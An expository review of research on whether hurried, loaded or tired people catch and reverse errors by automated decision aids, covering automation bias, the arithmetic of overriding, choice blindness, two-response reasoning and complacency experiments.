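# Detecting and reversing delegation to automated decision aids under time pressure, cognitive load and fatigue

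## What does it mean to catch and reverse a decision left to an automated aid?

A decision aid is a system that recommends a decision to a person or makes it for them. Examples include a dashboard warning light, software that proposes a drug dose to a doctor, and a chatbot asked which flat to rent. Research on how people use such aids began in aviation and has since spread to medicine, hiring and public administration.

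People use automated aids because they usually help. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, gave 26 British general practitioners 20 simulated prescribing cases each, with software advice that was right 70% of the time. The share of correct prescriptions rose from 50.4% before the advice to 58.3% after it. In 5.2% of cases, though, a doctor changed a correct prescription to an incorrect one after seeing wrong advice. The usual reassurance is that the person in charge can undo such errors. How far this is true of someone who is hurried, busy or tired depends first on what undoing a decision involves.

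A person delegates a decision by letting an automated aid make it. They can delegate a single decision by accepting a recommendation, as when a driver takes the ring road that a navigation app proposes. They can also set up a standing delegation, in which the aid keeps making decisions until the person ends it. For example, once a person switches on a junk-mail filter, it moves messages out of sight for years without further approval.

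People can take a decision back in two corresponding ways. An override rejects one output in favour of another decision, as when the driver stays off the ring road because she can see the queue, or when the owner of the mailbox retrieves a bank's letter from the junk folder. Withdrawal ends a standing delegation, as when the owner switches the filter off and sorts the mail by hand. Someone may rescue a message from the junk folder every week and never ask whether the filter should be on. Asking that requires what can be called reflective capacity, the ability to step back from a choice, including the choice to delegate, and assess whether it should stand. It also requires different evidence, because an override depends on one case, which is usually in front of the person, while withdrawal depends on a long run of cases, most of which the person has never looked at.

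The EU AI Act's provision on human oversight of high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 14*, separately lists the ability to "disregard, override or reverse the output" in a particular situation and the ability to interrupt the system with a stop button. Stopping a system may go further than one person ceasing to rely on it, since other people may depend on the same system. The article also says overseers should stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an aid instead of seeking and weighing other evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias lies in how a person decides and does harm only when the aid is wrong, so someone who follows a very good aid without checking it will still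 be right most of the time.

### The steps of a reversal

Suppose prescribing software proposes a dose that is too high. To correct it, the doctor first needs a reason to check, perhaps that the dose looks large for such a light patient. She must then verify it, which means checking the software's output against other evidence before accepting it, here the patient's record and a dosing table. Next, she must recognize that the dose is wrong and determine the correct one. Finally, she must change the order, even if that takes three more clicks and a written reason.

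A doctor checking a dose recommended by an automated aid may open the right table but misread it. She may also be fairly sure that the dose is wrong but let it through because the ward round is moving on. Researchers often use one term, appropriate reliance, to cover the abilities that fail in these two cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) explains it as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. This definition combines two abilities that can fail separately, and it presupposes that the person has checked the advice.

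Some invented figures show how the steps combine. Let the chance that the doctor notices a reason to check be 0.8. If she has noticed, let the chance that she verifies be 0.7; if she has verified, let the chance that she judges correctly be 0.8; and if she has judged correctly, let the chance that she acts be 0.9. Her chance of reversing the wrong dose is then

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.40.

No single step looks weak, yet she lets most of the errors through. The figures can be multiplied even if the steps are not independent, because each figure after the first is conditional on success at the previous step.

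A condition that halves any one of the four chances halves the overall chance of success, from 0.40 to 0.20. A condition that reduces each chance by only a tenth lowers the overall chance to about 0.26, a loss of a third that would be hard to find by studying any one step alone. If training made the doctor's judgment perfect and changed nothing else, her chance of success would rise only to 0.50, because she would still not look at many of the doses she ought to question.

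The steps also depend on the aid and the task. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, cite an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera to say that people are more likely to trust an aid too much when its output is harder to verify. For example, a doctor might look up a dose in ten seconds but find it much harder to check a risk score that doesn't show how it was calculated.

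### Creating pressure, load and fatigue

Time pressure is a time limit shorter than people would take if left alone. A one-minute limit on a task that people finish in twenty seconds creates no pressure, so an experimenter has to know the unhurried time first. The limit can apply to viewing the evidence or to answering. Someone who studies face matching, as Hua and colleagues have, could remove the two faces after a second and give the participant as long as she needs to think, or could keep the faces in view and require an answer within a few seconds. Brief viewing gives the participant poorer evidence, and more thought can't recover details she never saw, whereas a deadline for answering leaves the evidence intact but cuts short the checking and weighing. Both are called time pressure, but a finding about one may not hold for the other.

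Cognitive load is the demand that a second task or a complex case places on working memory and attention. In the simplest arrangement, participants supervise an automated system while doing something by hand, such as keeping a marker on a moving target. In another, they memorise a string of digits, make a decision with the aid's help and then recite the digits. Experimenters can also interrupt the work halfway through or make the case more complex, for example by giving the patient in a prescribing task more conditions and drugs. Lyell and colleagues did both in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*.

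The kind of load matters because different kinds may act on different steps. A tracking task draws the eyes away from the aid, so a person may never notice a reason to check. A complicated case keeps the person's attention on the problem but makes verification slower and judgment harder. Reviews differ in emphasis. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), link complacency, the poor monitoring of an automated system, to conditions in which manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Romeo and Conti report that automation bias also appears when people have only one task, and that it is more closely related to cognitive load than to multitasking itself. The two positions are compatible if a hard enough case can keep people from checking much as a second task does.

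Fatigue builds up over hours and outlasts the work that caused it, whereas load ends when the second task stops. Experimenters induce fatigue by restricting sleep or giving people a long, monotonous task. Other researchers compare the start of a working shift with its end. In all of these methods, other factors can be mixed in with fatigue. A long task also brings practice and boredom, either of which might change how often someone checks. Comparing the two ends of a shift lets researchers study real work, but the cases that reach a hospital at four in the morning may differ from those that arrive at noon.

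It is also hard to recruit the people whose decisions matter most, and they have little time to give. Goddard planned to put some of the doctors under time pressure but had to drop the condition because too few responded.

### What researchers measure

The oldest measures count errors. A commission error is following an aid's wrong output, as when a doctor cancels a safe drug because the software raised a false alarm. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. Doctors also miss problems when they have no software, so experimenters need a comparison group without the aid to attribute a missed problem to it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* includes such a group.

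Researchers can't tell from error counts which step failed. To see whether people looked at all, they can log the time people spend, the pages they open and the clicks they make. *Check the box!*, on software that preselects job applicants, similarly treats automation bias as a matter of how intensively people verify. Such logs are good evidence of whether people looked but weak evidence of whether they thought, because a person can open every page and still defer to the recommendation.

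Other measures require two answers from the same person, one before the advice and one after it. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, in which the judge makes the decision and the advisor suggests an answer. With a yes-or-no question, the informative cases are those where the first answer and the advice conflict. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts these cases into four outcomes, according to which of the two was correct and whether the person switched. The outcome is a negative consultation when the person switches from a correct answer to the aid's wrong one.

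*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* notes that nobody can infer reliance when a person's first answer agrees with the aid's advice. This excludes an important group of cases, in which the person and the aid make the same mistake. The person then has no disagreement to prompt a check, and her recorded answers look the same whether she verified carefully or not at all.

Rates of negative consultation also need careful reading because they depend on the denominator. Goddard's figure of 5.2% is a share of all cases, but a doctor could make this error only when the first prescription was correct and the advice was wrong. The advice was wrong in 30% of cases and the doctors began with the correct answer in about half, so if these were unrelated, the error was possible in only about 15% of cases. By this rough estimate, the doctors made the error in about a third of the cases where they could have. *Stuck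 on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) also divides by all assisted judgments to report a rate of about 7% among pathologists. It takes the measure from *Automation bias*, a systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), and cites the review's rates of 6% to 11% for other medical fields. Such figures look small partly because most cases in the denominator could not have produced the error.

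Some of the switches may have nothing to do with the aid. The pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in an image, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the software's estimate shown. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the same side of a 25% threshold as the true value. A pathologist who says 27% the first time might well say 23% two weeks later without any advice. Separating this inconsistency from the aid's influence would require a group that answers twice without the aid.

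For estimates on a scale, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice. With I for the initial estimate, A for the advice and F for the final estimate, it is

(F − I) / (A − I).

If a pathologist first estimates 40% tumour cells, the software estimates 60% and she settles on 45%, the weight she gave the advice is (45 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.25, because she moved a quarter of the way towards the software's estimate. The weight would be 0 if she had kept her first estimate and 1 if she had adopted the software's. Rosbach and colleagues cite an average of about 0.3 from general research on advice, and about 0.54 from a study in which general practitioners assessed cancer risk with an AI system's help.

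The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. It gives a negative number when a person moves away from the advice and a number above 1 when they move past it. Many researchers trim such values to fit between 0 and 1, which can hide strong reactions. An average also hides differences between people. A group in which half the people ignore the aid and half fully adopt its advice has the same mean as a group in which everyone moves halfway to the advice.

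The main limitation of the weight of advice is that it measures how far a person moved toward the advice, not whether moving was wise. If the true figure was 60%, the pathologist should have moved further, and if it was 40%, she should have kept her original estimate. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes the same point about the share of people who switch their answers. Measuring whether people catch errors requires separating the cases where the aid is right from those where it is wrong.

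### When overriding makes decisions worse

A person who readily overrides an automated aid will sometimes reject a correct output. Because a good aid is usually right, there are many more opportunities to make this mistake than to correct an error, so a readiness to override is not necessarily a sign of healthy vigilance.

Take a yes-or-no task and an aid with accuracy a. Let a person reverse a share c of its wrong outputs and a share f of its right ones. Reversing a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question always produces the right answer, so the person ends with the right outputs she left alone plus the wrong ones she reversed:

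a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c.

This is better than the aid's own accuracy a only if

(1 − a)c > af.

The left side is the share of all cases that she repairs, and the right side is the share that she spoils. Suppose that the aid is right 92% of the time, and that the person reverses half of its errors and 5% of its correct outputs. In a thousand cases, she repairs 40 of the aid's 80 errors and spoils 46 of its 920 correct outputs. Her final accuracy is 91.4%, slightly worse than the aid alone. To be more accurate than the aid while still catching half of its errors, she would have to reverse fewer than about 4.3% of its correct outputs.

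Equivalently, c / f must exceed a / (1 − a). If an aid is right 70% of the time, a person must be more than 2.3 times as likely to reverse a wrong output as a right one. At 92%, she must be more than 11.5 times as likely. The more accurate the aid, the better she must distinguish wrong outputs from right ones to improve on its accuracy. Someone who reverses both at the same rate cannot improve on an aid that beats chance.

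*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows in general terms that the same amount of overriding can improve decisions or make them worse. In one example, an aid is right in seven cases out of ten and a person overrides three of its recommendations. If those three are the wrong ones, all ten decisions end up correct. If all three were correct, only four decisions do. The results also imply that a person who overrides more than twice the aid's error rate will make fewer correct decisions than the aid would alone, however well she chooses which recommendations to override. For an aid that is 92% accurate, that limit is 16% of cases.

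People who override an automated aid can end up less accurate than if they had always accepted its advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, which means they reversed about 28% of the right outputs and 39% of the wrong ones. They could tell the two apart to some degree, but they reversed wrong outputs at only about 1.4 times the rate of right ones. With an aid of that accuracy, the ratio must be above 3 for overriding to improve accuracy. Participants' accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 66.9% across the four versions of the display, whereas agreeing with the system every time would have scored 75%. Haste is an unlikely explanation, since the interface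 kept people on each car for at least 20 seconds.

The condition treats all errors as equally serious, but often they are not. If missing a tumour does twenty times as much harm as ordering a needless scan, a doctor may be right to reverse many correct "no" outputs in order to catch a few wrong ones. Overriding is harder to justify when there are more than two possible answers, because a person can reject a wrong output and replace it with a different wrong answer. Checking also takes time, which the calculation leaves out but which is central to theories of when reconsidering is worthwhile.

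The same arithmetic makes the effects of pressure hard to interpret. If a tight deadline led the person with the 92% aid to stop overriding it altogether, her accuracy would rise from 91.4% to 92%, but she would no longer catch any of its errors. Something similar may have happened among the car buyers, who had no deadline. Those who saw only the system's overall verdict were right 61.8% of the time and overrode 43.8% of its wrong advice. Those who also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, each with an explanation, were right more often (66.9%) but overrode less of the wrong advice (35.4%). The drop in overrides could be chance, because Mishra and colleagues found no reliable difference across the four groups on the trials where the advice was wrong. The better-informed group was more accurate mainly because it agreed more often with the system, which was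 usually right.

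## How well do people check and revise their own earlier choices?

People correct their own choices through the same steps they use to correct an automated aid. Experiments on people's own choices rule out deference to a machine as the reason a participant leaves a mistake uncorrected. Researchers can also control time and attention far more tightly in a laboratory than on a hospital ward.

### Swapped photographs

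Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. In some rounds the experimenter laid the cards face down, slid the chosen one across the table and asked the participant to explain the choice. In three of the 15 rounds he used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected face instead, using a second card hidden behind each photograph. The faces were out of sight for about two seconds.

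Participants caught only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. One group saw each pair of faces for two seconds before choosing, another for five seconds, and a third for as long as they liked. Detection did not differ reliably between two and five seconds. It was higher with unlimited viewing, but even then people caught no more than 27% of swaps when the faces were less similar. Everyone could study the swapped photograph while explaining their choice, so unlimited viewing before choosing probably helped by giving people a firmer memory of the face they chose.

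Participants explained swapped choices as readily as their real ones. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. Some people cited features that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others revealed their original preference by praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were holding. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness. It suggests that a written justification is weak evidence that someone has checked a decision, since people can justify an outcome they would have rejected a moment earlier.

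Most participants could compare two faces but had no reason to check. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most would have spotted the swaps immediately if asked to look for them. They also found that people who caught one swap became suspicious, and that the detection rate fell when they excluded everything after a person's first catch. Participants misjudged their own vigilance. Of those who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed such a swap.

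Other researchers have since found choice blindness in many settings. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* lists replications with consumer products, moral decisions and reports of symptoms. The result stated in its title is evidence that forgetting does not fully explain the effect. The evidence is mixed on whether people are more alert when a choice matters to them. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found that they were not, but children in another experiment caught about 85% of swaps between familiar brands of chocolate.

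### Do people who say nothing fail to notice?

Participants who notice the swap may say nothing because they don't want to accuse the experimenter of cheating. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews after the experiment had ruled this out. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested the possibility more directly in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* and reached the opposite conclusion.

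In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer. In eight of 30 rounds, the computer showed the rejected photograph as their choice. Participants objected to 56% of these swaps at the time. The researchers then explained the trick and gave a surprise memory test, asking participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30. Participants identified 83% of the swaps they had let pass and wrongly picked about 3% of the unaltered pairs. The ten people who had never objected identified nearly seven of their eight swaps on average, and nine of them said they had taken the mismatches for part of the experiment. Of the 13 people who had objected to some swaps and explained why they had let others pass, 11 said they thought they had pressed the wrong key.

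Pupils widen when people are surprised, and participants' pupils widened more at swapped photographs than at unaltered ones, whether or not they objected. This is weaker evidence of awareness than the memory test, because Pärnamets and colleagues had earlier seen similar widening in people who accepted a swap and attributed it to mental effort without awareness of the change.

The result is also less clear for the kind of picture that Johansson and colleagues used. When Grassi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 23 people and black-and-white faces, participants objected to 60% of swaps but later identified only 29% of those they had let pass. The 29% is low partly because faces are hard to remember. Participants later identified only 53% of the swaps they had objected to aloud. As a rough correction, if people remember silent detections as often as spoken ones, and otherwise pick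 a swapped pair as often as they picked an unaltered one (9%), then they had noticed a little under half of the swaps they let pass. The true share could be lower, because someone who has just learned of the trick can work out which face she must have preferred and so identify a swap she had missed.

So the 13% in the original experiment probably understates how often people noticed, though nobody knows by how much. Someone who takes a photograph from an experimenter's hand has more reason to doubt her own memory than someone looking at a computer that may be faulty. If she notices a mismatch and says nothing, she still ends up with the wrong photograph, just as if she had missed it. But people who miss an error need help seeing it, while those who notice and keep quiet need an easy way to object and some assurance that the mistake isn't theirs.

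In both experiments, participants objected more often when they had been confident in their original choice. When choosing between faces, they also objected less often if the two were similarly attractive. Some said afterwards that they had barely preferred one picture to the other, and accepting the swap made little difference to them.

People can also reject an outcome that they did choose. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) arranged for participants to get the face they wanted through an action they had not intended. Participants rejected the face with very high confidence, and the mistaken rejection changed their later preferences. They were evidently monitoring their actions as well as the outcome, and the error in the action led them to reject the correct outcome.

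### A second answer with time to think

To test whether people improve a decision by reconsidering it, researchers need problems with a correct answer, unlike the question of which face is more attractive. In the two-response method, which Thompson and colleagues used in 2011, participants give the first answer that comes to mind, then see the problem again and take as long as they like to give a final answer.

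*Fast logic?* (Bago and De Neys, 2017) used the method to test a popular account of thinking, in which fast, effortless thinking supplies an answer that slower, more effortful thinking may then correct. If this account is right, people who correctly solve a problem whose obvious answer is wrong should mostly have started with a wrong answer.

One of their problems described a group of 995 engineers and five professional boxers. It said that a person picked at random from the group was strong, and asked whether that person was more likely to be an engineer or a boxer. Strength suggests a boxer, but an engineer is far more likely because the group has so many more of them. Other problems asked whether a conclusion followed logically from two premises. Some of these conclusions were believable but did not follow, and some followed but were hard to believe. The obvious answer was wrong in half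 of all the problems and correct in the other half.

To make sure the first answer was quick, the researchers set a deadline of three seconds. They based it on a separate group who only read the problems and clicked on an answer, which took just under three seconds on average. To occupy working memory, they had participants remember a pattern of four dots in a three-by-three grid while answering. Four experiments, with 419 people in total, used an instruction to be quick, the deadline, the dots, or the deadline and the dots together. Averaged over the four experiments, the answers to the misleading problems were as follows.

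| First and final answer | Engineers and boxers | Logical conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Right, then right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong, then right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right, then wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

People changed their answer about 13% of the time on the first kind of problem and 10% on the second. About three-quarters of the changes on the first kind and a little under two-thirds on the second were for the better. But most of the final answers that were right had been right from the start (75% on the first kind and 88% on the second). Neither the deadline nor the memory task reduced the share of answers that were right both times.

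Many people reached the right answer within three seconds while their working memory was occupied, and most of those who started out wrong stayed wrong even when they could take as long as they wanted. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that slow thinking mainly serves to correct fast thinking. In *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, De Neys later reviewed the wider evidence for the claim that only slow thinking can produce some kinds of answer, and found "no solid ground" for it.

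Some right first answers could have been guesses, because there were only two options. But guessing can't explain the whole pattern, since people were right both times on 91% of the engineer-type problems in which the obvious answer was correct, and individuals tended to respond the same way from one problem to the next. The researchers also discarded answers that missed the deadline (12% in the deadline experiment), and these may have come from people who needed to think. Discarding them might have inflated the averages a little, since 27% and 35% of answers were right both times in the experiment that only told people to be quick and had no deadline. *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity* describes a different objection, that people may answer wrongly because they misunderstood the problem and so had no correct intuition to follow or ignore.

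The table also shows that people were only about one and a half times as likely to reverse a wrong first answer as a right one. They reversed 15% of their wrong answers and 10% of their right ones on the engineer-type problems, and 11% and 8% on the logical problems. When the obvious answer was correct but they had given a different one, they corrected a much larger share of their errors, 55% on the engineer-type problems and 21% on the logical ones, though some of these errors may have been misclicks.

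Confidence helps to explain the difference. Participants spent longer on the answers they changed and had initially been less sure of them. They were very sure of the answers they kept, including the wrong ones. An answer that comes easily tends to feel right, so people give it little further thought. As a result, they are least inclined to revisit the errors that misleading problems produce.

### What slowing down adds

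The two-response method compares a person's hurried first answer with their considered second one, which can make reconsidering look more useful than it is. The better comparison is with people who answer once, at their own pace. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* reports both comparisons for two versions of the method, with about 200 people in each. Final answers contained fewer errors than the hurried first ones, so participants had corrected some of the errors that hurrying caused. But their final answers contained no fewer errors than those of people who answered once at their own pace, and in one version they contained more.

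Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), in *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, found a similar asymmetry in an experiment with 1,706 participants. They gave people well-known problems that invite errors about probability, and compared instructions to think fast or slowly with a control condition. Thinking fast clearly worsened performance. The evidence that thinking slowly improved on people's usual performance was ambiguous, and any benefit was small. Knowing the rule needed to solve a problem separately improved performance, which fits the idea that extra time helps most when people know how to solve the problem.

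Rushing clearly makes answers worse, which seems to conflict with the finding that a three-second deadline did not reduce the share of consistently right answers. *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* summarises the research as showing that time pressure and cognitive load reduce analytical answers, but only slightly. The size of the reduction probably depends on the problem. Bago and De Neys cut their problems to a few short lines and displayed most of the text before the clock started. When people have to read more or calculate, a deadline can make them skip steps that intuition can't replace.

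### Changes of mind within a second

People sometimes reverse a choice too quickly to have deliberately reconsidered it. *Metacognition in human decision-making* describes the best-known experiment on these reversals, which Resulaj and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2009. Participants judged whether a cloud of flickering dots was drifting left or right, and answered by moving a handle to a target about 20 centimetres away on that side. The dots vanished as soon as the hand moved. On some trials the hand started towards one target and then veered to the other, and these switches corrected an error more often than they introduced one.

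The standard model of such decisions explains the first answer by accumulation of evidence. Each moment of viewing adds a noisy scrap of evidence to a running total that starts at zero. The person commits to one option when the total reaches a bound at B, and to the other when it reaches −B. Suppose that the evidence favours the correct option at an average rate μ and has a noise variance of 1 per unit of time. The odds of committing to the right option are then

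e^(2μB) to 1.

A higher bound makes decisions slower and more accurate. If a person is right 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1), halving the bound lowers accuracy to 67% (2 to 1) and cuts the average decision time by almost three-quarters. The model typically represents the effect of a deadline as a lower bound, because people who expect to run out of time settle for less evidence.

The model has to be extended to explain why people change their minds after the dots have gone. Signals take time to travel from the eye and to become a movement, so when the hand starts to move, evidence from the last moments of viewing has not yet entered the total. Resulaj and colleagues proposed that accumulation continues after the first choice, and that the person switches if the late evidence carries the total back to a second bound within a time limit. Otherwise, the first choice stands. *Changes of Mind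 in an Attractor Network of Decision-Making* notes that Resulaj and colleagues let both the second bound and the time limit vary to fit the data.

The model implies that errors will attract more reversals than correct choices do. After a mistaken commitment the remaining evidence tends to pull the total back, and after a correct one it tends to push the total further on. In the simplest version, with evidence of constant strength, the person reverses wrong commitments

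e^(2μD)

times as often as right ones, where D is the distance from the first bound back to the second. Reversals improve accuracy only if this ratio exceeds the odds that the first choice was right, which is the same condition that applies to overriding an automated aid. Here it reduces to D > B. In words, the person should switch only once the total has passed back through zero and the evidence as a whole favours the other option. With a first choice that is right 80% of the time, a second bound at one and a half times the distance B gives a ratio of 8, comfortably above the 4 required. A second bound only half as far back as zero gives a ratio of 2, and someone that quick to switch would do better never to switch at all.

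A deadline can also shorten the period after the commitment. In this simple version, the ratio does not depend on how long that period lasts, so shortening it reduces good and bad reversals by the same proportion. The person can still tell errors from correct choices as well as before, but she has less time to reverse the errors, and a lower first bound has given her more of them.

People sometimes change their minds even when they receive no new evidence after their first decision, as Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2020) observed in *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*. Most of these reversals followed unusually slow first responses, which suggests that people who struggled to decide remained unsettled afterwards. *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making* found that the physical effort of a movement also affects how readily people switch.

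### From people's own choices to an aid's

If people treat an automated aid's decisions much as these participants treated their own, they would let a plausible error stand unless something prompted them to check it. A second look would correct only a minority of the errors that resemble the obvious answer. People would also be poor at choosing which outputs to reverse. On the misleading problems, participants were about 1.5 times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one. At that ratio, a person's reversals would lower the accuracy of any aid that is right more than about 60% of the time. Extra time without new evidence, as in many cooling-off periods, would add little for people who had not been rushed. Hurry would do the most harm in tasks where people have to gather evidence before they can judge, as the accumulation model implies.

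People might check an aid's answers better or worse than they check their own. They may defend a choice because they made it, and might judge a machine's answer more coolly. But they may also assume that the machine knows something they don't, so Shaw and Nave put wrong answers from an AI system into similar reasoning tests. The errors may differ too. Bago and De Neys wrote problems to mislead human intuition, but an aid can fail in ways that look absurd to a person, and participants were much better at correcting their more obvious slips.

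Another difference makes the prediction look optimistic. The people who chose between photographs had formed at least a faint preference before the swap, and could in principle compare it with the face in front of them. Someone who asks a chatbot which flat to rent may never form a preference, and then she has no earlier choice to compare with the recommendation. The participants who objected did so because they noticed a mismatch of this kind. People also tend to delegate decisions they feel unsure or indifferent about, and participants were least likely to object when they were unsure of their choices.

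The time scales also differ. In the dot experiment, the corrective evidence was already on its way to the brain and arrived whether or not the person wanted it. A doctor who accepts a suggested dose and opens the next patient's record gets no more information about the first patient unless she goes back to look.

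## Do people miss more of an aid's errors when they are busy with something else?

People miss some of an aid's errors even when they have nothing else to do, and how many they miss depends heavily on the task. Researchers need to know this baseline to measure the effect of being busy.

### Catching errors with full attention

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied people using a simple flight simulator in which an automated system monitored for malfunctions. Participants watched the gauges, a relatively easy task, to spot the malfunctions it missed. When this was their only task, they did so very efficiently, whether the system's reliability stayed constant or varied.

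People can also handle an imperfect aid well when they classify pictures. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, asked 132 people to sort 256 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as dog, chair and truck. For three-quarters of the photographs, participants could see which categories an AI classifier favoured and how confident it was. Each person worked with one of three classifiers, of which one was less accurate than people, one about as accurate and one more accurate. All three improved participants' accuracy, even the least accurate one. Participants also came close to a theoretical ceiling, which counts a photograph as correct if either the person or the classifier could identify it alone.

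To get near that ceiling, participants had to know which answer to believe on each photograph. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest three reasons why they could. People are expert at recognising everyday objects and know how good they are at it. Participants had to rate their confidence in every answer, which may have made them deliberate. They also saw the correct answer after each photograph, so they could learn when the classifier tended to fail. The researchers concluded that participants showed no automation bias, but their test was lenient because it compared them with someone who always accepts the classifier's answer. A participant can do better than such a person and still accept some of the classifier's wrong answers on photographs she would have got right alone.

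Doctors made less accurate diagnoses when a chatbot's recommendations contained errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources. Half of the doctors received error-free recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other group. On a broader score that also covered reasoning and proposed next steps, the groups averaged 84.9% and 73.3%.

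These averages understate the harm, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If those doctors matched the error-free group's 90.5% on the sound cases, they must have been right in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice to average about 76% overall. Not all of those correct diagnoses necessarily involved catching an error, because a doctor who never opened the recommendation could also be right. No group worked without the chatbot, so we don't know how many cases the doctors would have solved alone. The 62% estimate would also be too low if the planted errors made doctors distrust the sound advice.

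The three tasks differ most in what a person must do to check the aid. Anyone who looks at a gauge can see that its pointer has left the normal position, and a person can compare a classifier's answer with the photograph beside it. To find out that a proposed diagnosis is wrong, a doctor has to work through much of the case herself, which is the work the advice was meant to save. The car buyers described earlier, who left most of the wrong advice uncorrected, also had no quick way to find out what a used car should cost. The doctors also had at most three wrong recommendations to learn from, whereas people classifying photographs saw the result of nearly 200 aided decisions.

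### Adding other tasks

The technical report *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the multi-task experiment from the 1993 paper. Twenty-four adults used a joystick to keep a moving target centred and switched pumps on and off to keep fuel at the right level, while an automated system monitored four gauges. In every ten-minute block, 16 malfunctions shifted a pointer from its normal position. When the system detected one, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

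For the constant group, the system's reliability never changed. It detected 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block for half of this group and 9 of 16 for the other half. For the alternating group, reliability switched between those two levels each block. Both groups had detected malfunctions at similarly high rates when they practised without the system. They did not differ reliably in the first block with it, but in all 11 later blocks the alternating group caught more of the malfunctions that the system missed. The alternating group's detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the system off. The constant group then improved, but still did not reach the alternating group's level.

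Parasuraman and colleagues took this as evidence of complacency. To explain it, they drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer, who proposed that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that the view becomes harder to change if the device keeps behaving the same way. Changes in reliability would prevent people from forming such a fixed view. The researchers could also rule out two simpler explanations. Extra practice with misses did not explain the alternating group's better performance, since people with seven misses per block did no better than people with two when reliability was constant. The group also did not neglect the joystick or the fuel to watch the gauges, because the groups performed about equally well on both.

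The groups performed equally well on the other tasks, which doesn't quite fit the idea that people have a fixed amount of attention to divide. If the alternating group gave the gauges more attention, it should have done worse on something else. Participants may have had some attention to spare, or an experiment with 24 people may have been too small to detect the difference.

Lapses like these can be hard to see in the performance of the person and the system together. If the system detects a share r of malfunctions and the person catches a share d of the rest, the total share detected is

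r + (1 − r)d.

Suppose the system detects 87.5% of malfunctions. If a person catches 80% of the rest, the total detected is 97.5%, and if they catch only 30%, it is still about 91%. The total is also about 91% when the system detects just 56.25% and the person catches 80% of its misses. Someone who looks only at the total therefore cannot tell an inattentive person with a good aid from an attentive person with a poor one, but the difference appears when the good aid fails altogether.

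A more reliable aid also gives people fewer chances to discover that it can fail. At the malfunction rate in this experiment, an aid that detected 99% of malfunctions would miss about one an hour. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that even with an aid that reliable, complacency would limit performance after a total failure.

The best-known evidence that being busy makes people miss an aid's errors is that participants detected them efficiently when they had one task and poorly when they had three. However, the 1993 paper covers only 40 people across two experiments. In the multi-task experiment, the researchers also told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges would be automated, though they still had to catch what the system missed. Participants may therefore have neglected the gauges partly because they were following instructions. This can't explain the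 difference between constant and alternating reliability, because everyone in that experiment received the same instruction, but it could explain part of the difference between one task and three.

Another experiment in the 1992 report gives more direct evidence that the tasks competed. When the computer took over steering or fuel management, participants responded faster to the gauges and seemed to detect malfunctions more accurately, though the benefit shrank with practice. The researchers also inserted small slips into whichever task the computer was performing and asked participants at the end of a block what they had noticed. Participants reported 50% of the slips in steering, 40% in gauge monitoring and 25% in fuel management. Because they had to wait to report the slips, these figures reflect memory as well as attention.

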